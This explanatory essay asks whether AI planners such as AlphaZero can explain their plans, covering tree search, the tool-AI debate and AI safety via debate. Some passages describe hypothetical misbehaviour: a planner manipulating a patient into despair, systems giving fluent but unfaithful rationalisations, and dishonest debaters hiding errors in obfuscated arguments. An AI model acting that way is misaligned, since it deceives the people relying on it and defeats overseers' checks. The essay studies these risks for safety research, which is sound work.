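# Can an AI explain the consequences of its plans? AlphaZero and the gap between planning and explaining

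## How AlphaZero plans, and what explaining a plan would require

In December 2017, the London company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a computer program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no human games or advice on strategy, and it learned by playing itself until it could beat a champion program in each. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that in a thousand games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

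AlphaZero is a planner, a system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences, but it does not explain its plans. An explanation of a plan states the consequences the planner predicts and why it chose that plan over the alternatives, in a form a listener can use. In *Game Changer*, written with DeepMind's help, the chess players Sadler and Regan (2019) wrote that AlphaZero "cannot yet explain to us directly what it has learnt". They added that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was confident that new tools would change this. Whether his confidence was justified depends on whether the inability is a fundamental limit or an accident of design, which writers on AI safety debated in 2012 and again in 2022.

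A single move shows the difficulty. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) includes ten of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish. In one, AlphaZero, playing White, was already two pawns behind at move 21 when it put a bishop on g5, where a Black pawn could take it. Five moves later it was a rook and a pawn behind, but it went on to win.

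If a club player asked what the bishop move was for, a human annotator could explain that Black's queen stood on h7, beside its king, with almost no safe square to go to. The queen never moved again, and White exchanged it on h7 at move 35. White could give up material because Black was in effect playing without its strongest piece for fourteen moves. That is a decent explanation of the move, but AlphaZero has no way of giving it, or any other.

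### The network and how it learns

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search that uses the network repeatedly. The network takes in a board position, s, and outputs a policy, p, and a value, v. The policy assigns each legal move a probability, which measures how promising the move looks. The value is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and 1 is a win. Thore Graepel, one of AlphaZero's developers, told Sadler and Regan that the policy reduces the breadth of the search, because the program spends little time on unpromising moves, and the value reduces its depth, because the program can estimate how a line will turn out without playing it to the end.

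The network starts with random settings and plays nonsense. During training the program runs a search of 800 simulated lines before each move, and the search produces its own distribution over moves, written π, which is usually better than the raw policy. When the game ends, the rules supply the result, z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

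The first term grows as the predicted value gets further from the game's result. The second grows as the policy gets further from the move probabilities produced by the search. The third penalises large parameters, with λ setting its weight. A better network improves the search, which then provides a better training target for the network. In chess, Silver and colleagues trained the network for 700,000 steps on about 44 million games, which took nine hours on several thousand specialised chips.

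That formula does not reward the network for explaining why a move is good. The value is trained only on the game's result, so the network learns to forecast that White will win, whether or not it registers how. The policy is also trained without the lines that the search examined. The training record for each move holds only the position, the search's distribution over moves and the final result, as *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) explains for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends. When a trained policy gives a move a probability of 0.6, that number therefore reflects a great many searches whose contents were discarded.

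### The search

To choose a move, the program builds a search tree, a branching record of moves and replies. It grows the tree one simulation at a time, starting each one from the current position and picking moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once. The program then stores the policy's probabilities on the new branches and includes the value in the running average for each move that led there.

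At each position on the walk down, the program picks the move a with the highest score under this rule, which AlphaZero took over from AlphaGo Zero:

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value returned by earlier simulations that played move a from position s, from the point of view of the player to move. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the policy gave to the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. The second part of the score is a bonus for moves with a high prior and relatively few visits. This bonus shrinks as a move's visits accumulate, so the search depends mainly on the priors at first and on the averages later.

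Take a position with three moves, c = 1.5, and 100 visits so far, so that √N(s) is 10.

| Move | Prior P | Average value Q | Visits N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.10 | 60 | 9 / 61 ≈ 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.25 | 30 | 4.5 / 31 ≈ 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.00 | 10 | 1.5 / 11 ≈ 0.14 | 0.14 |

So far, the visits have been exactly proportional to the priors, so the bonuses are nearly equal and the next simulation goes to the move with the highest average, which is the second. If the averages did not change, the 30 simulations after that would also go to the second move, which would then have 61 visits and overtake the first.

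That overtaking matters because in match play AlphaZero chooses the move with the most visits, which need not be the one with the best average. Had the clock run out at 100 simulations, it would have played the first move, with an average of 0.10, and left the second, with 0.25, on the table. Anyone who explained the choice by saying that the first move had the best prospects would be wrong about this search. The policy favoured the first move from the start, and the search had not had time to overturn it. (With more simulations the two usually come into line, so this is mostly a problem for short searches and close decisions.)

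AlphaZero's Q for a move is the mean value of all the positions that the search evaluated beneath it, so no single line contains the whole reason for the choice. Conventional chess engines such as Stockfish instead pass values up the tree by minimax, assuming that each side takes its best option at every turn. A move's score then comes from one position at the end of one line, and "this move leads there" accurately describes where the score came from. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging makes AlphaZero's search less sensitive to the network's errors, which tend to cancel in a large average, whereas minimax carries the biggest error up to the root.

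### What the program can show, and what is missing

AlphaZero can print its chosen move, its estimate of the result, the number of visits each alternative received, and the main line, which is the sequence of moves its search rates best for each side. In 2018, Silver and colleagues published a diagram of the search for a position from the Stockfish match. It shows the tree at five stages, from a hundred simulations to a million, with the value and visit count of the ten most visited positions at each stage. White's candidate moves included pushing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually pushed a different pawn, to d5.

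That picture shows that the program searched c6 and gradually settled on d5, but not what was wrong with c6.

Main lines have the same gap. For the French Defence, a common opening that starts 1. e4 e6 2. d4 d5, the 2017 paper gives AlphaZero's expected continuation as 3. Nc3 Nf6 4. e5 Nd7 5. f4 c5 6. Nf3 Be7. A teacher would add that White is using its pawns to take space in the centre and that Black's pawn is on c5 to attack them. The main line includes none of this commentary. It does not distinguish the consequences that matter from the incidental ones. It ends at a position that AlphaZero has rated, but gives no reason for the rating. It also leaves out the alternatives, so a listener cannot tell what they lacked.

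With more work, a program can extract some of this from the search tree. In *Towards Explainable MCTS*, Baier and Kaisers (2020) built tools that answer questions about a finished search in two simple board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough. MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero's search. A user can ask why the program recommends one move or why it doesn't recommend another, then move down the tree and ask again about later positions. The tools first cut the tree to a few relevant branches, such as the recommended move and the one the user had in mind. They then summarise each branch by counting how often the simulations beneath it reached certain outcomes, such as a piece being captured or a goal square being reached.

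This supplies contrast, which the main line alone lacks. But people, rather than the planner, decided which outcomes to count, listing them in advance for each game. Baier and Kaisers left it to future work to extract such a list automatically, for example from a neural network. Their counting would also be harder to apply to AlphaZero, whose simulations mostly stop in the middle of the game, where the network supplies a number instead of an outcome. The count may miss an event beyond the last position in the tree, such as the exchange of that queen on h7 fourteen moves later.

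### A readable tree and an unreadable network

Two quite different obstacles stand between AlphaZero and an explanation, and people often run them together under the phrase "black box".

Each entry in the tree is a legal position that anyone can set up on a board, and each branch is a move, so a patient person could check any part of it. The whole tree is too large for anyone to read. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, a post on DeepMind's website, wrote that a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and the best conventional engines tens of millions. The figure for AlphaZero looks low for serious games. In the 2017 match it examined about 80,000 positions a second and had a minute per move, which comes to nearly five million positions for each move.

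The network's judgement of a position, by contrast, is compact, consisting of one number for the value and a list of probabilities. The computation behind it is much larger and is not expressed in terms that chess players use. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a network of 20 main layers, each ending in 16,384 unlabelled activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next). Researchers have since found human chess concepts in these activations, but only through separate experiments, and the program does not report these concepts when it moves.

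The best figures on how much the search and the network each contribute come from Go. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while the network alone, playing the move its policy rated highest, reached 3,055. The gap is more than 2,000 points, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Yet the network alone was rated close to the earlier AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which reached 3,144. An explanation would therefore have to cover both the network, which plays strong Go without any search, and the search, which provides most of what makes the full program superhuman. These ratings are for one Go program at five seconds a move, and the balance between search and network may well be different in chess.

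Summarising can deal with the size of the tree, but making the network readable requires something closer to translation. Even a good summary of the tree is an incomplete explanation, because the tree depends on the network. The network supplies the value at the end of every branch, and branches are often missing because its policy gave them a low prior. If the club player asks why AlphaZero did not consider some natural-looking move, the literal answer may be that the policy assigned it a prior of 0.01, with no further explanation available.

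### From a foreseen consequence to a listener who understands

Explaining a consequence takes three steps, each of which can fail separately. The system has to represent the consequence (it is *foreseen*) and state it in its report (it is *reported*), and the listener has to grasp the report (it is *understood*).

In the example of the bishop on g5, perhaps some part of the network represents the fact that Black's queen cannot get out. Or it may respond to a looser pattern, a queen next to its king behind certain pawns, which was associated with winning in millions of self-play games. Both would produce the same high value, and the training formula treats them the same. If the network represents the trapped queen, it still has no way to report it, because its only outputs are policy and value. If it responds only to the looser pattern, it contains no representation of the trapped queen for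 even a good reporting tool to find.

A listener may not understand even a correct report of a plan. In a 2018 DeepMind post, Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, said that AlphaZero's habit of moving its king to the centre of the board goes against shogi theory. To a human eye, he said, such moves seem to put AlphaZero in danger, yet AlphaZero stays in control. If the true reason for such a move rests on an idea that shogi theory does not contain, an accurate one-sentence explanation will not make people understand it.

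A listener who understands an explanation still needs to know whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the choice. A plausible account of a choice that something else produced is a rationalisation. McGrath and colleagues draw this distinction when they ask whether people will be able to give explanations that reflect a model's actual computation "rather than some alternative rationalisation". They worry that faithful explanations will be mostly out of reach if the network's internal representations are nothing like human concepts.

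The annotator's story about the trapped queen is true of the position, but it may not be why AlphaZero chose the bishop move, and the game score cannot settle that. One could test the explanation by shifting a pawn so that the queen has an escape, running the search again, and checking whether it visits the bishop move much less often. If AlphaZero still played the move, the trapped queen was probably not its reason. The test is imperfect, since moving a pawn changes other things about the position too. The distinction hardly matters to a student who wants to play better chess, because a sound reason for a good move is useful whatever its source, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict what the program will do in a new position or know whether to trust it there.

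People are not reliably better at explaining their choices. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how. Chess players rely on the same kind of knowledge when they say a move felt right. So being unable to explain a good move does not by itself show that AlphaZero lacks something every human expert has.

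In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a more awkward failing. Shoppers in one study were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, and they strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost all denied that it could have had any effect. AlphaZero has the failing Polanyi described, because it acts well but offers no reasons. A planner that could talk might also misreport its reasons, as the shoppers did. It might cite the trapped queen because chess commentators cite such things, when it had chosen the move for another reason.

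## The dispute over whether the inability is fundamental

The dispute began in 2011, six years before AlphaZero, as an argument about how to build AI safely. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a small organisation concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. The institute's researchers feared machines that would pursue goals of their own. Karnofsky asked why anyone would need to build such a machine. If a computer could predict what would follow from each possible action, its programmers could have it display the predictions and leave people to act.

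### A machine that only reports

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. A driver enters a destination, the program displays a route, and the driver can add a constraint and ask again. The program never steers the car. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, include a sketch of a general version, which Karnofsky emailed to Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, on 18 May 2011. Condensed a little, it looks like this:

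```
utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())
for each possible action:
    outcome = prediction_function(action, data)
    if utility_function(outcome) is the highest so far,
        make this the leading action
report($leading_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function, which scores outcomes by how well they match what the user wants. The loop predicts the outcome of each action and keeps the action with the best score. The last line shows that action to the user through an interface that breaks the plan into parts and displays the program's predictions for different times and conditions.

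Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to do anything that existing people and computers couldn't. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn picked the same one, and neither of them commented on the last line.

A year later Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute, and a forum member reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In it, Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents, both of which start by calculating which action would score best. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the intermediate outcomes it predicts and the other actions that scored well. Such a summary would contain most of what an explanation of a plan requires. Karnofsky believed that practically all existing software could run this way, and his examples included Rybka, a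 chess program.

AlphaZero supports half of this. Its programmers can easily separate choosing a move from playing it, but preventing a planner from acting doesn't enable it to explain its plans, and what AlphaZero can print is far from the summary Karnofsky described.

Karnofsky's picture also depended on how people had built software up to then. In another of the 2011 emails, he wrote that people had designed the great majority of superhuman programs themselves, rather than letting them learn from the rules, a goal and a simulated world, and he gave chess as an example. AlphaZero learned chess in the way he thought unusual, which matters for the last line of his sketch. The people who write a route planner decide that one number stands for minutes and another for kilometres, so displaying its reasoning is largely a matter of labelling, but nobody decided what the activations in AlphaZero's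 network stand for.

### Deep Blue's answer to "Why?"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered the critique within months in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He lists four components that Karnofsky had named without saying how they would work. The program needs a way to understand what the user wants, a model of the world that predicts consequences, a way to find a good plan without trying every possible action, and a function that explains the plan to the user.

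The way a program searches for a plan makes its choice harder to explain. No program can try everything in a world as large as the real one, so it uses shortcuts like AlphaZero's priors. The plan it chooses depends partly on which plans those shortcuts make easy to find, and an honest explanation of the choice would have to include their influence.

Yudkowsky used Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to illustrate the difficulty of explaining a plan. If it told you that you would lose unless you moved a pawn, and you asked why, the answer would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences, with a rating at the end of each.

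A few moves can produce a tree of that size. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, three moves by each side produce 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences, and one more move raises the number to more than 21 billion.

Justifying the advice doesn't require most of that tree, though. To prove that every other move loses within three turns, Deep Blue would have to show only one winning reply by the opponent to each defence. That leaves about 30³, or 27,000, lines. A chess coach might do far better by saying that, unless the pawn moves, the king has no way out when a rook checks it along the back rank. An idea like that can rule out nearly all the defences at once.

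Deep Blue's tree records a search without explaining it, but a short explanation may still exist. Finding one requires ideas such as "trapped king", which the tree doesn't contain. Baier and Kaisers had to list such ideas by hand for their own tools. Some moves may also work only because of thousands of unrelated details, in which case no idea covers all the lines of play, and any explanation much shorter than the proof would be false. The case for a fundamental limit depends heavily on such moves being common, and Yudkowsky's example can't show how common they are.

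In his other example, a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The explanation might take only one sentence, but people can't verify by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as predicted. They could make the protein and check, but with a plan they can try only once, they would have to accept the crucial step on faith.

### Rewarding a plan for being understandable

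Yudkowsky thought that the obvious remedy, scoring plans partly on whether people can understand them, would create new failures. He borrowed an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies, in terms the patient easily understands, that there is none and that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction come true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

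That failure comes from rewarding accurate predictions regardless of whether the result is good for the patient. A program rewarded only for good results would be rewarded for telling the patient something false whenever that led to a better result. Yudkowsky argued that "show the user a plan" sounds harmless in English but becomes much less so when someone has to write down what the program should maximise. He did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

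These failures require a program that chooses its words by predicting their effect on the listener. In the comments below the reply, Karnofsky proposed a design without that feature. He started from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Karnofsky's program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" Fixed procedures with no utility function would do the printing and answering.

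Yudkowsky replied that Karnofsky seemed to imagine AIXI as "a sort of spirit containing thoughts" that some simple procedure could expose. AIXI makes its predictions by combining an enormous number of programs. These programs only have to predict the next input, so one might represent the world as atoms and another as something no person has thought of. A fixed printing procedure could not identify which part of these programs corresponded to the user's house.

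Explaining a plan's effects is difficult for a separate reason: every action has a vast number of consequences, and people who ask about effects mean the ones they care about. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't know that people value music may not mention the loss. It can't avoid such omissions by listing every consequence, because the list would never end.

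These replies leave Karnofsky with an awkward choice between a fixed procedure, which can't work out what its listener needs to hear, and one with a model of the listener, which it can use to manipulate them if training rewards it for their reactions. Yudkowsky wrote that a superhuman planner with readable thoughts was "not unthinkable" but "would at the least be hard", and he expected that keeping parts of his own future AI understandable to its programmers might be 30% of the total headache.

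Karnofsky answered that ordinary programmers solve this problem all the time. Google Maps doesn't work the way his mind does, and a dump of its calculations would mean nothing to him, but its route map shows him what it predicts and roughly why. Yudkowsky countered with the program that won the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought that anyone would struggle to say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that the winning team had good interfaces for finding out why, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

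### Christiano and Soares, June 2022

By 2022 some programs could hold a conversation, and the argument resumed in the comments on a post by Nate Soares, who then led MIRI. The post defended MIRI's early interest in recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could repeatedly redesign itself to become more capable. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, returned to what Yudkowsky had written to Karnofsky.

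Christiano quoted the passages about the grandmother and the spirit containing thoughts, and argued that they made sense only if an AI weak enough to be safe would have trouble telling which consequences matter to people, or trouble explaining them. He thought GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, already understood enough about what people care about, and could even pick out the consequences worth mentioning from a longer list. He also saw nothing in AlphaZero's kind of planning that would make it harder to put into words, because people had written the planning algorithm and it was simple.

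That last point holds for AlphaZero's search but passes over its network, whose judgements of positions nobody wrote.

Soares replied that the explanations language models gave in 2022 were not impressive in the relevant way, and that he did not expect them to generalise. He predicted that AI systems would have to change before they became really dangerous. When Christiano pressed him, he agreed that GPT-3 could cope with the burning house, which he had used as an example of how hard it is to specify exactly what you want. He meant the kind of understanding that would let a machine do programming or engineering without human help. His rough test was based on what a human engineer can do, which is to study a hard design problem and tell you the solution, or look through a large body of faulty code and tell you the fix, even when the fault depends on subtle behaviour of the whole system. Soares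 doubted that an AI could do either before it was close to being a good engineer or programmer.

Christiano and Soares disagreed less on this point than it seemed, since both tied explaining to understanding. Christiano thought a language model could explain the consequences of its plans whenever it understood them. Soares thought models still lacked the understanding that mattered, and that today's explanations were little evidence of what would happen once models had it.

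Christiano claims that a language model can report what it foresees. Even if he is right, this connects only two of the three links in an explanation of a plan. When a language model proposes a plan and is then asked about the plan's consequences, it makes a new prediction, which may be accurate even if it played no part in the choice. The model can therefore predict the plan's effects correctly and still be wrong about why it chose the plan. The examples available in 2022 also did not show whether planning and talking about consequences go together at a high level. GPT-3 could talk about consequences but was a poor planner, and AlphaZero was a superb planner but could not use language.

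Another commenter doubted that the success would carry over to large questions. A robot can tell you that it will put the red block on the blue cylinder, and a language model can explain its answer in a reading test. But if you ask which tax policy a country should adopt, and what each feature of it would cost and achieve, most of the thinking behind the answer may be opaque or hard to put into sentences. A finance minister with human advisers also acts on a summary of economic models without reading them, and accepts the summary partly because other economists could check the models. There may be nobody who can check a superhuman planner's reasoning.

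### How much the existing systems count for

Christiano also argued that existing systems are evidence for or against the prediction that powerful AI will make plans with consequences it can't explain. Existing systems that make such plans would support the prediction, he wrote, so existing systems that don't must count against it. That evidence could be weak if the person making the prediction had been quite confident beforehand that early systems wouldn't make such plans.

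An example with invented numbers shows how much that exception matters. It compares two views formed before anyone had built a large language model. Under the first, explaining comes with understanding, and language models that can explain simple plans have a 95% chance of appearing. Under the second, powerful planners will be unable to explain themselves, but weak systems may still explain simple things, so such models have a 70% chance. When they appear, the odds shift towards the first view by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and someone who started undecided would now give it a 58% chance. If the second view had given such models only a 20% chance, the factor would be 4.75, and the same person would give the first view an 83% chance.

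We also can't apply the factor of 1.36 again for each new model. Five independent observations of that strength would combine to about 4.6 to 1, but successive language models aren't independent. Once GPT-3 had explained simple plans, the next model was likely to do so too under either view.

Soares described his position in similar terms, saying that he lost a few "Bayes points" to Christiano every day. He meant that events kept turning out in ways that Christiano's view had made slightly more likely than his had. He thought the losses were small because his view was vague about when language models would stop improving. Christiano complained that nothing seemed able to contradict Soares's view "until the end of days". The complaint is partly fair, because events can't give much support to a view that allows for almost anything in the meantime.

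Soares said he would be surprised if coding assistants such as GitHub's Copilot improved smoothly until they could write something as complex as Twitter by themselves. Coding systems have made a lot of progress towards that since 2022, which counts against his expectation about what language models can do, but it doesn't show whether they can explain what they have done.

AlphaZero seems to support Soares's position, and Christiano raised the example himself. He wrote that anyone who cited AlphaZero as a planner that can't explain its plans would seem to be predicting that this inability is "fundamentally hard to overcome", so that it would not be easy to train a similar system to explain the consequences of its actions. He asked whether Soares wanted to endorse that prediction. Soares, who was travelling and called his reply off the cuff, addressed several of Christiano's other points but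 did not mention AlphaZero.

It's a pity that he left the question alone, because AlphaZero's silence by itself hardly separates the two views. DeepMind never trained it to explain anything, so both would have expected it to say nothing. An attempt to add explanations would be more informative, as some further invented numbers show:

| Observation | Chance if explaining comes with understanding | Chance if powerful planners can't explain | What it does to the odds |
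|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, never trained to explain, doesn't | 99% | 99% | Nothing |
| A serious attempt to add explanations succeeds | 80% | 30% | 2.7 to 1 for the first view |
| A serious attempt to add explanations fails | 20% | 70% | 3.5 to 1 for the second view |

Real attempts are harder to judge, because a failure may mean only that the researchers had too little money or used the wrong method, and an apparent success may be fluent commentary unrelated to the search.

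### Three claims that evidence can test

The participants in these exchanges argued about at least three claims, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the others.

Christiano read Yudkowsky's remarks as implying that an AI able to pick out the consequences people care about, and describe them well, is already powerful enough to be a threat. GPT-3 was a counterexample for simple plans, which Soares agreed it could handle. The claim is still open for plans whose consequences take an expert to follow. A fairly weak system that gave correct and useful explanations of what a much stronger planner was doing would be evidence against it.

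Christiano put to Soares the prediction that explanation is hard to add to a strong planner. It would be true if most of what AlphaZero's network has learned matches no idea that people have or could learn. It would be false if a moderate amount of extra work produced explanations of AlphaZero's moves that passed tests, such as correctly predicting that it would not put the bishop on g5 if Black's queen had an escape square. Researchers can test the prediction on board games, without waiting for more powerful AI.

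Explanations may also be easy to produce, but honest ones hard to reward. Christiano himself thought a version of this worry "quite serious and real". GPT-3 might well be able to describe the consequences that matter, but someone would still have to design a training signal that makes a system use that ability truthfully. Christiano calls the underlying difficulty "inaccessible information". *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes how a model may learn something accurately because it helps with prediction, even though nobody can construct a reward that gets the model to explain it clearly and honestly. Fluent, convincing explanations don't count against this claim, because a system trained to please its listeners would produce them too. Testing the claim requires a way to compare a system's account of a plan with what actually led the system to choose it.

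## Theoretical arguments for and against a limit on explanation

Some arguments try to show that a strong planner must be hard to explain, no matter who builds it. If sound, they would settle the dispute without any tests. The main ones concern the size of the proof behind a good move, the detail lost in any short account, the judgements that experts can't put into words, and the rewards people would use to train a system to report on its plans.

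### The size of a proof

Suppose a planner claims that a move is best and the listener wants proof. If each side has b legal moves at every turn and the planner looks d moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, there are b^d lines of play. A proof can skip most of them. As in the Deep Blue example, showing that the move guarantees a certain result takes only one answer to each thing the opponent might play, or b^(d/2) lines for even d. To show that no other move would have done better, it has to go through all of the planner's options and give one good reply to each, which takes another b^(d/2). The main line belongs to both parts, so the smallest proof has this many lines:

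2b^(d/2) − 1

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed this minimum in 1975, and the Chessprogramming wiki credits the formula to Michael Levin in 1961. With 30 legal moves in each position and a depth of ten, the formula gives about 48.6 million lines, out of 590 trillion in the full tree. Someone who checked one line a second, day and night, would need a year and a half to check them all.

The number of lines in a proof depends heavily on how many replies the opponent has. In an attack that gives check at every move, the defender may have only two legal replies to each check, so five rounds produce 32 lines, which a patient listener can check. AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 is much harder to prove. White exchanged the trapped queen fourteen moves later, and a proof covering fourteen moves by each side would need about 10²¹ lines.

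Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, suggests that even a cleverer proof that avoids listing lines of play can't always be short. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether White can force a win in chess generalised to n by n boards is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. For problems in the class NP, every "yes" answer has a short certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly (in polynomial time). If every won position in generalised chess had such a certificate, every problem in EXPTIME would have one too, and NP would equal EXPTIME. Hardly anyone expects that, though nobody has ruled it out.

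*Re: Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, a 2004 message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, takes the theorem as evidence that chess will always have a "hard core of tactics that resists simple analysis". The theorem doesn't establish this, because it concerns ever larger boards, on which the hard positions may be rare, whereas people play on 64 squares. On a fixed board, a big enough table could list the outcome of every position, as endgame databases already do for up to seven pieces. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether AlphaZero's moves in ordinary games have short explanations.

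Size alone proves even less, as Fraenkel pointed out with the game of nim. Two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Even a moderately large game of nim has more possible moves than chess, but its winning strategy is very easy. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and always leaves an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of three, four and five (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number, so the winning move takes two objects from the heap of three. Any reply makes at least one column odd, and the player can then make every column even again.

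The binary-column rule for nim explains every winning move in a game tree too large for anyone to read. No rule that is quick to apply can do the same for all of generalised chess, but many particular positions may have an idea that works as well as the nim rule.

### One line instead of the whole tree

But an explanation doesn't have to be a proof. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to check a claim by following a single line through a tree too large to read. Two AI systems offer answers to a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which wins. In the paper's Go example, a novice can't tell whether a move that AlphaZero recommends is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply to the move, the first can reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score. In the earlier example,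 the judge would follow ten moves instead of checking 48.6 million lines.

One line of argument can stand in for the tree because each debater chooses the branch that most damages the other's case. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of her figures must be wrong, and Bob points to it. She then has to split that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Alice could not have hidden the error anywhere in the range, even though the judge checked very little of it.

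Irving and Christiano's group also worked out how much such a judge could settle in principle. A judge who checks one statement can settle questions of the form "is there an x that passes the test?", which make up NP. If an opponent may answer, the question becomes "is there an x that passes whatever y the opponent chooses?", and each further statement adds another choice to the question. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, but it isn't known to include generalised chess without such a limit, where a forced win may take exponentially many moves.

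The judge can have very little work to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of debate in which one debater writes down every step of a computation and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. For a computation of a million simple logical steps, the judge has to read only about 23 bits: 20 to learn which step is in dispute and three to check it. The paper proves that a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the size of the input, is enough for every problem that efficient debate can decide.

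A debate can therefore give a judge good grounds for believing a claim without explaining why it is true. The novice who watches the Go game learns that the recommended move won against strong resistance, but still has to work out why. If a chess line stops after ten moves, there is no final result, and the judge has to evaluate a position that may be as puzzling as the first one.

The debaters can help with some of this. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about holidays in which Bob recommends Bali, Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. Each statement gives a reason that addresses the point on which the choice depends at that stage. But the debaters never compare the beaches or the weather, because a debater who drops one argument for another loses. The traveller therefore hears the arguments that decide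 the debate, which may leave out many of the trip's consequences.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate also relies on an honest debater being able to find the flaw in a false argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials, many about physics questions, with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

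They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no factors below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't tell which, and dividing the ranges again doesn't help. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always find the false half because he was assumed to have unlimited computing power. The same procedure fails here because both debaters have realistic limits.

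Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because an argument about factors looks suspicious next to a proof that the test works. They were more worried by a general strategy that worked on their physics questions. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is likely to be true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then uses it to support the answer. If the answer is wrong and the debater makes ten such claims, all independent, the chance that they are all true is about one in a thousand. The opponent can be almost certain that there is an error but may have no idea where it is.

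Honest arguments can look much the same as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano describe two honest arguments on the physics questions. Each had reached around 30 claims with less than half of its tree filled in. To favour the honest side at the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident. If an argument has a hundred independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%.

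The problem matters for AlphaZero because an expert's reasons may be short only when stated in the expert's own concepts. A physicist can be justifiably confident in an answer but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. AlphaZero's network condenses experience from millions of games, and defending its judgement one variation at a time may require an argument so long that neither copy in a debate can identify which variation would refute it.

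*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that change the rules of debate so that an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which loses much of the advantage of following a single line of argument.

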